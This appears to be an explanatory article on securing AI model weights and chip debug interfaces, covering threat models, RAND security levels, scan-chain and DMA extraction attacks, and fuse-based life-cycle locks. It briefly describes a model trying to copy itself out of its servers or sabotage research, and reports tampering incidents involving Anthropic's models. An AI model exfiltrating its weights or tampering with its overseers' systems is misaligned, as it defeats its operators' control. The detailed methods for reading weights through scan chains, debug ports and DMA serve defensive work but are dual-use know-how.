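# Securing model weights and debug interfaces on deployed AI hardware

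## What is being protected, and from whom

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as the graphics processor (GPU) in a data-centre server or the neural processor in a phone or car. To run a model, it must hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in memory it can read at full speed. The chip also has debug ports, which let an engineer halt it and read its internal state. Engineers need these ports to manufacture and repair the chip, but a thief who reaches them may be able to copy the weights. The ports must therefore be secured against thieves without locking out engineers, throughout the chip's working life and as it passes between several firms.

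Weights are worth stealing because they hold most of what a developer paid for, in a form that anyone can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

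Theft also removes any safeguard outside the weights. The AI developer Anthropic limits its model Mythos 5 to invited users and releases Fable 5 more widely. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 adds broader filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the same model as Mythos 5, without the added filters.

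### How large the target is

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes. Storing each parameter in four bits cuts the larger figure to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and a thief can compress the weights this way before copying them out. Small devices hold far less. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus gave Semiconductor Engineering the example of five million 16-bit weights, which take up ten megabytes.

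Defenders of large models rely on the size of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, sets a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy out. The draft states that this method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave those machines.

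Fine-tuning can break that condition. Many firms start from a model whose weights are public and train only a small addition to it. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the developer leaves a d × d weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), so that the layer computes with W + BA. The addition has 2dr numbers and W has d², so with d = 8,192 and r = 16 the addition is 1/256 the size of W. At that ratio, the addition to a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 550 megabytes, which can be sent out in nine minutes under the one-megabyte-per-second limit. A thief who can download the base model needs to steal only the addition. If the base model is secret, the addition is of little use without it.

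### The path from file to arithmetic

Weights are stored as an encrypted file. The host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerator, obtains the key and decrypts the file into its own memory. It then copies the weights over PCIe, the link between its processor and the accelerator, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. For each pass through the model, the accelerator reads the weights from HBM into small, fast memories on the chip itself (SRAM), and from there into the circuits that do the multiplication.

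The service loads the model weights into HBM once. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights then stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs, in large contiguous blocks and a predictable order. Someone who captures the raw bytes can use that regularity to work out where each layer begins and what shape it has, without the software's memory map.

| Place | Ordinary server | Server with confidential computing |
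|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Readable | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe link | Readable | Encrypted |
| HBM | Readable | Readable, behind access control |
| On-chip memory and multipliers | Readable | Readable, behind access control |

Confidential computing, the right-hand column, is a set of processor features that prevent a machine's system software from accessing a program's memory. On current Nvidia data-centre GPUs, it restricts who can read HBM but does not encrypt the data stored there. Jain and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to speed, since the GPU rereads the weights on every pass. They estimate that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and conclude that most deployed models run without it.

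On phone-class chips, the processor and the neural accelerator share one memory. *Tessera* (2026), a design for such chips, keeps the weights encrypted in that memory and decrypts them inside the accelerator. The decrypted weights are still held in on-chip SRAM, because the multipliers cannot use encrypted values, and test wiring reaches that SRAM.

### Why chips have test and debug ports

A large accelerator packs tens of billions of transistors onto around eight square centimetres of silicon, and one speck of dust can ruin it. In the simplest yield model, defects are scattered at random with density D, and the share of chips of area A that have no defects is e^(−AD). At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the share for an eight-square-centimetre chip is e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. The maker has to find the defective chips and locate each flaw, because it can often switch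 off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

A chip's outer pins reveal too little of its internal state for testing, so designers link its storage cells into scan chains, which are long shift registers used only in testing. The tester shifts a pattern in, lets the chip run for a clock cycle, shifts the result out and compares it with the correct one.

Failure analysis requires the same access. When a chip fails, an engineer has to narrow the fault to one block before cutting the package open, and the finding may prevent the same fault in the next production run. Other faults appear only in the field, after months of heat or under a workload that the manufacturer never tested. To diagnose those, the engineer wants to stop the chip at the moment of failure and read its registers and memory, which then contain a customer's weights. A debug port subject to every software restriction would be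 useless for this, since the software may be what crashed.

### Terms for the locks

Chip makers address this conflict by opening ports at some stages of a chip's life and closing them at others. The chip keeps a lasting record of its stage in fuses, which are bits of on-chip memory that the maker can write once and nobody can restore. The recorded stage, called the life-cycle state (test, manufacture, production, return or scrap), determines which ports are open. The root of trust enforces this. It is the small part of the chip that starts first, holds the chip's secrets and checks everything loaded after it.

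Those checks use two cryptographic tools, hashes and public-key signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash unpredictably, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so 32 bytes can identify a whole firmware image. In a public-key signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A chip that only checks signatures doesn't need to store the private key, so a thief who opens one chip can't use what's inside to sign commands for the others.

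Someone could record a validly signed message and send it again later. To detect such replays, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a reply whose signature covers that number.

In attestation, the chip signs a statement containing its identity, the hashes of its firmware and its configuration, and a nonce from a remote verifier. The verifier checks the statement before sending anything valuable, such as the key to the weights.

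### Who touches the hardware

The chip maker designs the accelerator, burns its fuses and usually holds the keys that sign firmware and authorise debugging. The board maker mounts the chip with its power regulators and connectors, and so decides whether the debug pins connect to a socket. The operator runs the machine. Its staff control the host's system software and the management network, and they can open the rack.

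The model developer owns the weights but often owns none of the equipment they run on. According to Jain and colleagues, a developer in a rented data centre controls a virtual machine and the serving software inside it, but not the servers, the links or the other tenants. Each tenant rents time on the hardware and should have access only to its own share.

One firm may fill several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, operates them and trains its own models on them. With a phone, the buyer is in effect the operator. RAND also lists on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently and the developer must rely on whatever protection is built into the hardware and the model file.

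### Attackers, by what they can reach

A remote user can send requests and read answers, but can reach memory only through a software flaw. With enough time, the user can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, which locking a port does not prevent. Unauthorised use is a lesser loss than theft because cutting off access ends it, whereas someone who has stolen the weights can keep using them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the route on the day it confirmed a tip about it, and nobody had taken weights.

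A fellow tenant has closer access. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, TunnelS, in which a host with modified drivers copied out HBM contents while the PCIe link was idle, without interrupting the victim's work. They also list a neighbouring tenant's GPU on the same high-speed fabric as a threat, but claim only that it has "potential visibility" into other GPUs' memory. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that once needed a probe on the board and now work remotely, through power-monitoring software or through circuits that share a reprogrammable chip with the victim.

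The operator's administrator has full control of the host. On an ordinary server, that is enough to steal the weights, because they pass through the host on their way to the accelerator. Lee and colleagues note that such an attacker may not need to attack the accelerator. Confidential computing exists largely to exclude the administrator, but an open debug port would let the administrator bypass its protections.

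A repair technician has a legitimate reason to open the case, attach instruments and send parts elsewhere, and may carry the maker's own diagnostic tools. Weights fade from memory gradually after the power is cut. Lee and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, in which the attacker reads ordinary memory modules before their contents fade. Keys burned into fuses do not fade, so a returned chip can remain sensitive long after it last held a model.

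The owner of a phone, car or camera can also be the attacker. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes that the attacker wants the model inside a protected area of the processor, and controls everything outside that area once the maker has set up the device. It also assumes that the attacker could not interfere during set-up and cannot start unauthorised boot code. These are large assumptions, because an owner can buy ten units, ruin nine of them and spend a year on the attack.

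A state with a laboratory can attack the chip itself. Lee and colleagues list lasers that flip single bits, fine needles that read internal wires, layer-by-layer imaging that recovers a whole design, and malicious circuits added during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the threat models for commercial confidential computing exclude physical attacks. Sources disagree about how exposed HBM is. Lee and colleagues report that some GPU threat models treat it as trusted because it sits inside the package, while Jain and colleagues count it as open to hardware probing. Hermes, the physical attack that Jain and colleagues cite by name, reconstructed a model from traffic on the PCIe link, which is much easier to tap than HBM.

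### RAND's security levels

Access is one measure of an attacker and resources are another. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" and defined a security level (SL) for each, as the protection needed to thwart that class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the classes:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
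|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

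Insiders are in the third row despite having far less money than the syndicates, because they already have access. A security level describes a whole organisation, so a perfectly secured chip does not bring its operator to SL4 if another copy of the weights is on a poorly guarded server. The wording is also weaker for the highest level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

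RAND said in 2024 that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that nobody could yet reach SL5. By 2026 people were still using the scale as a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, to distinguish them from a new series for research secrets. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

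The draft standard is fairly specific about accelerators, calling for a built-in root of trust, an identity key fused in at manufacture, attestation, and memory that the host cannot access. But it is mainly concerned with a laboratory using its own models on a network with no outside connection, which is very different from a rented GPU or a phone.

### AI systems as attackers

RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and AI systems reduce how much of each an attack takes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which draws on misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that attackers with AI work faster and across more targets with fewer resources, and that this matters more than exploit writing alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the original RAND study, also expects AI to strengthen less-resourced attackers.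 Anthropic's report covers only abuse of its own products, but the company's own testing is consistent with the conclusion. In evaluations before release, Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be a meaningful leap in offensive cyber skill.

AI helps some of these attackers more than others. A remote user or fellow tenant with a capable model may now manage software work that required a team in 2024, so a table that lists a lone attacker with $10,000 as modestly skilled probably understates the threat. The technician and the state laboratory gain less because, although AI can help them interpret a measurement or search a firmware image, someone still has to open the rack and probe the hardware.

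The model may also be the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider, though version 0.1 of their standard has no measures specific to it. Anthropic rates the risk that its models will tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that gives them access. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised this rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A model already runs on the accelerator that holds its weights. If it also has an administrator's tools, it can reach the debug ports just as an administrator can.

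## Ports and memories through which weights can leave

Weights can leave a running machine by at least nine routes. Four use test and debug circuits on the accelerator, three go through other devices in the server, and two depend on software that leaves copies in memory or on disk.

| Path | What it reaches | Who needs it | Usual closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTAG and similar test access ports | Registers, and often any memory on the chip's internal bus | Chip and board engineers | Life-cycle state in fuses, signed unlocking |
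| Scan chains | Storage cells in the logic, including intermediate results | Factory testers, failure analysts | No scan mode after manufacture, or clearing registers on entry |
| Memory self-test | On-chip SRAM, including weight buffers | Factory testers, self-checks in the field | Overwriting first, reporting only pass or fail |
| On-chip trace | Instruction addresses, and on some chips data values | Firmware and performance engineers | Same lock as the debug port |
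| Direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe | Host memory, and any accelerator memory exposed on the link | Drivers, network and storage cards | A hardware filter on each device's addresses |
| Data-processing unit (DPU) | Network traffic, and host memory through DMA | Cloud operators | Verified boot on the DPU, the same address filter |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Power, firmware and console, and on some boards the debug pins | Data-centre staff | Separate network, strong login, signed firmware |
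| Crash dumps | Whatever was in memory at the failure | Developers, support staff | Leaving weights out, or encrypting the file |
| Uncleared memory | The previous job's data | Nobody | Clearing before reuse |

### Test and debug circuits on the chip

JTAG, the most common debug port, needs only four wires: a clock, a mode signal, data in and data out. An engineer shifts in an instruction one bit per clock tick, and that instruction connects one of the chip's internal registers to the data wires. Some instructions only return the chip's model number or check the solder joints on the board. Others operate a debug module, which can halt a processor core and read the data at addresses on the chip's internal bus.

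JTAG is slow but still fast enough to steal model weights. At an illustrative clock rate of 20 megahertz, it transfers one bit per tick, or 2.5 megabytes a second before overhead. At that rate, copying a ten-megabyte model from a small device takes four seconds, and copying a 140-gigabyte model takes about 16 hours if the debug module can reach HBM. A thief who already has the encrypted weights file needs to read only the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes or less.

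Scan chains usually leave out the dense SRAM blocks that buffer weights. Designers instead use memory self-test, in which a small controller beside each memory writes patterns and checks that they read back correctly. An ordinary self-test overwrites whatever the memory held, but diagnostic modes send out the memory's contents so that an engineer can see which cells failed. If such a mode can read before it writes, it leaks the weights that the last program left there.

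On-chip trace records what a processor core does without halting it. The trace circuit captures instruction addresses and, on some chips, the data values the core loads. It stores them in a buffer or sends them out through pins. Weights pass through an accelerator far too quickly for a trace to copy them all. But the small control processor that prepares the accelerator may handle the key that decrypts them, and a short trace taken while it does so could contain the key.

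### A model recovered through the scan chain

An attacker with scan access may not need to reach the weights, because intermediate results can reveal them. In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu (2021) described what they called the first attack of this kind on machine-learning hardware. Their attacker is an outside company that tests chips for the manufacturer and so has legitimate scan access. It has reverse engineered the position of each storage cell in the chain, and it knows the number and types of layers in the network. It can choose the network's inputs, let the chip compute, stop the clock, switch to test mode and shift out the contents of the register that holds a neuron's output.

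Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. To find one weight w in the first layer, the attacker sets every input to zero except the one that w multiplies, and gives that input the value c. The output is then

f(c) = max(0, wc + b),

where b is the bias. Once c is large enough to make the output positive, the attacker takes a second reading with c increased by a small amount δ. The two readings give

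w = (f(c + δ) − f(c)) / δ and b = f(c) − wc.

In the paper's worked example, the neuron begins to respond at c = 0.61. Readings around c = 1.4 give the correct weight of 0.0385 and bias of −0.0236.

The second layer's weights are harder to recover because changing one network input alters many first-layer neurons, and their effects mix. The attacker therefore uses the weights already recovered to calculate an input that leaves only one first-layer neuron active. The change δ then reaches the second layer through that neuron alone, multiplied by one known weight and one unknown weight. Dividing by δ and the known weight gives the unknown weight. The same procedure works for each later layer.

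Finding a suitable input requires a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of inequalities. Potluri and Aysu also tried random search on a computing cluster, but it tested more than ten billion candidates in a week without finding a suitable input. Some neurons output zero when the attacker activates only one preceding neuron, because both the weight and the bias are negative. For those, the attacker also activates a neuron with a known positive weight, strongly enough to keep the output above zero.

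The attack recovered six small networks, the largest of which had 100,480 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. Recovering that network took about 43,000 queries, and no parameter was off by more than 2^−49. An earlier attack that used only the network's final outputs needed about three million queries for the same network and left errors of up to 2^−29.4. Both attacks recover the model almost exactly, so the main practical benefit of scan access is that the attacker needs fewer queries.

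Potluri and Aysu ran the attack on a simulated accelerator. Their networks used 64-bit numbers and only the simplest kind of layer, and they left lower-precision networks to future work. Large language models have other kinds of layer and far more parameters. At the same ratio of queries to parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 30 billion queries, each with a stop and a readout. The method is therefore a more realistic threat to a small model in a sensor or camera than to a large model in a data centre.

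The attack works only if the chip keeps the neuron's output when it switches from normal operation to test mode. Designers of cryptographic chips had faced the same problem years earlier, and one of their defences resets the chip's registers at that switch. Potluri and Aysu thought such defences could also work on accelerators, though they would require some extra design effort and hardware.

### Memory access through the server's other devices

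Two attacks reported in 2026 needed no test equipment. One started from a server's management devices and the other from an ordinary application. Both relied on direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without involving the processor in each transfer. Servers depend on DMA because copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights through the processor would be far too slow.

The usual safeguard is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU. It holds a table of the addresses that each device may use and blocks requests for any others. If the operator disables the unit or lists too many addresses in the table, a compromised device can read memory it doesn't need.

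Two devices in a modern server are particularly useful to an attacker. A DPU is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Cloud operators use it to handle networking, storage and encryption where the tenant's software can't reach them. A BMC is a small computer on the main board that lets staff restart, reinstall and monitor the server remotely, even when the server is off.

Eclypsium, a hardware-security firm in Portland, demonstrated an attack through a data processing unit (DPU) on an Nvidia computing platform. Lyngaas (2026) reported it for CNN on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. According to the full text on Scripps News, an attacker with access to the DPU can read and modify code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers used this access to change a model's weights. One altered model output a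 much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another generated advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of tampering.

The attack works only if the operator has disabled certain security settings, and the attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the United States capable of using the method against a chosen target. The attack also takes some technical skill, though AI agents can supply much of it.

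Nvidia replied that Eclypsium "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". It said strong memory access protections can block the attack, and that it welcomed working with Eclypsium. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said how well they work depends on how operators configure and use them. Two independent specialists who reviewed the findings at CNN's request found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack. The two companies therefore differ little on the technical facts, and the size of the risk depends on how many operators leave the protections off.

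The demonstration changed weights, but stealing them would need much the same access. An attacker has to find particular weights in memory before altering them, and can then copy them too. The DPU also handles the server's network traffic, so it may offer a way to send the copy out. Confidential computing should help on servers that use it, because it also keeps other devices out of a protected virtual machine's memory.

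An attacker can get control of the DPU or BMC in more than one way. In the 2026 conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov of Eclypsium presented a way around secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU. Secure boot checks that a device runs only approved start-up code. He used the bypass to install malicious code that runs before the DPU's operating system, and then attacked the host's memory through DMA. For the BMC, Scripps News reports that researcher HD Moore disclosed several vulnerabilities in summer 2026 that would give the access Eclypsium's attack needs.

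Operators can't always close this path, since some security tools use it. Nvidia's DOCA Argus, for example, runs on BlueField DPUs and reads selected parts of the host's memory through DMA to look for intruders. Because Argus runs on a separate device, malware on the host can't easily switch it off. But an operator who installs it has to let the DPU read host memory, and so must protect the DPU at least as carefully as the host.

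Monitoring software can also have debug interfaces. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) covers a flaw that the firm Lava found in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that publishes GPU temperatures, memory use and errors. Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the program to the internet without a login, reporting on more than 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter also exposed debugging pages that an attacker could use to exhaust the program's memory and crash it. Lava first blamed the operators for the open pages, then found that Nvidia's official, unmodified package exposed them too. The program's output contains no weights, but outsiders could use it to see which GPUs a server had and how busy they were, which helps a thief choose a target.

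### Neural processors that act for unprivileged applications

In a phone or a camera, an attacker may need only an installed application. The operating system prevents one application from reading another's memory, but the neural processor fetches data by DMA, often without applying those restrictions. A malicious application can submit a job that names an address the application itself may not access. If nothing checks the address, the neural processor reads or writes there for the application. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a component with more privileges than the attacker misuses them at the attacker's request.

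Danduri and Machiry (2026) describe *Speed Kills* as the first in-depth study of such attacks through AI accelerators. They built a tool for the study, DeputyHunt, which uses a large language model. The New Indian Express reports that six of the seven accelerators they tested could be made to carry out privileged operations for malicious applications. The flaw affected more than 128 chip designs and potentially more than 100 million devices.

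*Speed Kills* is about the privileges an attacker gains, and stolen weights are only one possible result. On chips where the processor and accelerator share memory, an application that can read arbitrary addresses can also read any model held unencrypted there, even if the model's file on disk is encrypted.

Checks can fail in the driver, the part of the operating system that passes jobs to the accelerator. *Security Lessons from Auditing the Linux accel/ethosu Driver* (Bilal, 2026) describes an audit of one such driver that led to seven fixes in Linux. The problems included access beyond the end of a buffer and arithmetic overflow. An overflow can defeat a check that looks correct. Suppose that a driver adds a job's starting position to its length, as 32-bit numbers, and accepts the job if the sum is within the buffer. If the starting position is 4,294,967,040 and the length is 512, the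 sum exceeds the largest 32-bit number and wraps round to 256. The driver then accepts a job that begins about four gigabytes past the start of the buffer.

Hardware restrictions can limit the damage from such mistakes. *FlexServe* (2026), a system for running language models on phones, switches the neural processor between a protected and an unprotected mode. In protected mode, a small monitor program hides the neural processor's control registers from the operating system and sets the SMMU so that the neural processor can reach only protected memory. When the mode ends, the monitor reverses both settings. Ordinary applications therefore cannot run jobs on the neural processor while it has access to the protected weights.

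In the reverse attack, another device reads the neural processor's memory. *Tessera* guards against this by restricting the SRAM that holds decrypted weights to requests carrying the neural processor's DMA identifier. If a compromised operating system directs any other device to that memory, the hardware aborts the transfer.

### Crash dumps and leftover memory

When a program fails, the system can save its memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that a developer can look for the cause. A model server's dump may contain decrypted weights, even if the operator encrypted every other copy. Nvidia's tools can write a dump when a GPU program faults, and a full dump includes the GPU's main memory. A lighter version omits that memory but keeps the registers and error details, which are often enough to find the fault.

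The danger comes mostly from support teams copying dumps to shared storage, attaching them to fault reports and sending them to suppliers, who are outside the controls on the original server. An attacker who can crash the server may also be able to create a dump at will. Operators can reduce the risk by disabling full dumps on machines that hold valuable weights, or by encrypting each dump as the system writes it and keeping the decryption key off the server.

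Weights can also stay in memory after a job has finished normally. When a program releases memory, the system marks it as free but doesn't necessarily erase it. A later program that reads the memory before writing to it will find the old contents. The simplest remedy is to overwrite memory before anyone else can use it. Overwriting 80 gigabytes of HBM at three terabytes per second takes about 27 milliseconds. That delay is negligible when a server changes tenants, but it takes up much of the accelerator's time if jobs switch many times a second.

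Tessera describes an attack on the smaller memory inside a phone's neural processor. The attacker interrupts a legitimate job after the accelerator has decrypted its weights into SRAM, and schedules a malicious job to run next. That job reads the weights left in SRAM and returns them as its own results. Tessera's defence is to clear the memory before the second job starts. The hardware or trusted firmware has to do this, because an interrupted or crashed program can't be relied on to do it. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) notes that IBM's Telum, a server processor with a built-in AI accelerator, clears temporary data automatically.

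### How openings arise in the design

Many openings exist because the designer of one block expects another block to do the checking. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. One module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. Each request is a 50-bit packet with fields for an address, data and two control bits, but none for the sender's identity or privileges. The module also keeps its "ready" signal on permanently, so it accepts every request.

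In simulation, the researchers sent 31 unprivileged requests, and the module forwarded 30 of them to the accelerator's working parts. The other had an unassigned address, so the module accepted it and passed it to a dummy destination. Some of the forwarded requests went to parts that control DMA, which an attacker might use to expose or redirect weights in memory. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products based on NVDLA are vulnerable, since a chip maker can filter requests before they reach the module. They recommend adding such a filter, including the sender's identity in each packet, or accepting a request only after an authorisation check.

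Designers can look for known mistakes of this kind in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Several hardware entries apply to debug access and leftover data:

| Entry | Weakness | What it could mean on an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1191 | Missing or faulty access control on a debug or test port | Anyone who connects to JTAG can read memory |
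| CWE-1244 | The wrong debug access level for an internal asset | A basic debug login also opens the weight buffer |
| CWE-1243 | Secrets in fuses unprotected during debugging | A technician can read the chip's fused key |
| CWE-1258 | Sensitive values left in place when debugging starts | Scan mode finds the last neuron's output |
| CWE-226 | A resource not cleared before reuse | The next job finds the previous job's weights |
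| CWE-1220 | Access control that is too coarse | Any sender can configure the accelerator's DMA |

### Finding the openings before manufacture

Fixing these weaknesses before manufacture is much cheaper, because nobody can rewire a finished chip. Hasan and colleagues describe the usual process, in which engineers list what needs protecting, decide who might attack it and how, and plan tests. The engineers then check the code that describes the circuit, which software uses to generate the physical layout, and change the design where a check fails.

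Simulation runs the circuit description on chosen inputs, so it can miss a fault that only some other input would trigger. Formal verification tries to cover every possible input. The engineer writes a rule, called a security assertion, that the circuit must never break. For a debug port, the rule might be that the data output must be zero whenever the chip is in its production state and no valid debug unlock is active. The verification tool then either proves that no sequence of inputs can break the rule or returns one that does, which shows the engineer how the leak happens. On a large design, it may run out of time or memory before doing either.

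A badly written assertion can pass without protecting anything. If its starting condition can never occur, the assertion is always true. An assertion may also check only a signal meaning "port locked" while the data wires still carry secrets. *Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write assertions and includes rules against both mistakes. The system identifies the CWE entries relevant to a design and a threat, prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 to write assertions about each, and removes any that refer to signals the design doesn't have.

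On a JTAG debug module, Assertain produced 30 correct assertions covering 11 CWE entries, while GPT-5 alone produced 12 covering six. Assertain also found two architectural flaws, and GPT-5 alone found none. On an encryption block with known bugs, however, Assertain covered six entries and GPT-5 alone covered 11. These counts show how much assertion writing the system can save an engineer, but a long list of correct assertions can still omit the most important one.

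A proof also applies only to the circuit description and assumptions the engineer gave the tool. It does not cover a manufacturing fault, or an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage to make it skip a check. Manufacturers therefore also test early samples of the physical chip and hire specialists to try to break into them. Islam and colleagues note that tests on physical chips run at full speed but reveal little of the chip's internal state, and that penetration testing depends heavily on the tester's skill. They also found that security research had concentrated on GPUs, with much less work on TPUs and other specialised accelerators, and that no standard platform existed for checking the security of any of them.

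## Fuses: how a setting is made permanent

The fuses that record a chip's life-cycle state must keep their values when the power is off, and nobody who later holds the chip should be able to reverse them.

### How a fuse or antifuse stores a bit

A fuse starts as a narrow strip of metal or silicon compound that conducts well. To write a 1, the chip drives a large current through the strip for several microseconds. Ten milliamps through 100 ohms, for example, produces ten milliwatts of heat in a strip about a micrometre long. The heat and current push atoms out of the narrowest part, which raises the resistance to many thousands of ohms.

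An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor. It is usually the oxide layer inside a transistor, and silicon dioxide breaks down at roughly one to one and a half volts per nanometre. A two-nanometre layer therefore withstands an ordinary one-volt supply, but five volts create a permanent conducting path through it.

To read either kind, the chip passes a small current through the bit and compares the result with a reference. A poorly burned bit can give a result close to the reference, so it may read differently as the chip warms up or ages.

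Nothing on the chip can return the displaced atoms or repair the oxide, so a bit set to 1 stays at 1, but an unburned 0 can still become a 1. Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the Jetson modules that run AI models in robots and cameras, gives the example of a fuse field with the value 1, which can change to 3 or 5 but never to 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0.

Designers can use this by making 1 mean "debugging disabled", so that an attacker who gains control of the programming circuit can close debug ports but can't open them. For some settings, though, burning the fuse makes the chip less secure. For example, one fuse field in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, turns off the protection against old firmware. A field like that needs protection against writing as well as erasure.

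### What the fuses hold

The industry group behind Caliptra lists the contents of its fuses in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The main ones are:

| Contents | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the unique device secret | 64 bytes | Deriving the chip's identity and other keys |
| Hashes of debug keys | 8 × 48 bytes | Recognising who may reopen debugging, and how far |
| Hashes of firmware keys | Up to 16 × 48 bytes | Recognising approved firmware |
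| Revocation bits | 4 bytes per key and algorithm | Rejecting a key that has leaked |
| Minimum version of the main firmware | 16 bytes | Rejecting old firmware |
| Life-cycle tokens | 16 bytes each | Authorising a move to another stage |

Caliptra uses the life-cycle state to decide whether debugging is open. Other chips also have a simple flag for it, such as Jetson's ArmJtagDisable.

Fuses take up much more silicon than ordinary memory, so they hold hashes of public keys instead of the keys themselves. To reopen debugging on a Caliptra chip, an engineer needs two signatures, one from an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. The two public keys total 2,688 bytes, 56 times the size of the fused hash. The engineer sends the keys with the request, and the chip hashes them and compares the result with the hash in its fuses.

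The version counter prevents rollback, in which an attacker installs old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The chip rejects any version below the number in its fuses. Since fuse bits can only change from 0 to 1, the simplest counter burns one bit for each increase and counts the 1s. Sixteen bytes then allow 128 increases over the chip's life, so a maker would normally save increases for releases that fix a security flaw.

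Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest Jetson series, accepts firmware signed with any of 16 keys. Its fuses hold only one hash, which Nvidia's tools compute from the hashes of all 16. The owner can revoke the first 15, and the last presumably has to remain because a module with no valid key could never start again. Storing one hash saves space, but it commits the owner to all 16 keys, and Nvidia's *Fuse Configuration File* tells users to prepare every key pair before burning the hash.

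Caliptra has a separate slot for each firmware key, and the maker can fill all but the first after the chip has shipped. Malicious software could burn the hash of an attacker's key into a blank slot. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), the start-up code therefore locks the slot of the key it has just accepted, and every higher slot, until the next cold restart. It leaves the revocation bits writable, so the chip's owner can still revoke a key on a running machine.

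A full slot is much safer. About half of the 384 bits in a hash are 1s, and an attacker who can only add 1s needs a key whose hash also has a 1 in each of those roughly 192 places. The chance that a given key fits is about one in 2^192.

### Sealing a partition

Caliptra's fuse controller, the circuit that reads and writes the fuses, divides them into 16 partitions. To write, firmware sends the controller an address, the data and a command. CHIPS Alliance's integration specification says all three must come from the same authorised sender. If the sender changes partway through, the controller aborts and accepts no more writes until a cold restart. It also blocks writes to a location that already holds data, because a second write may damage the fuse array.

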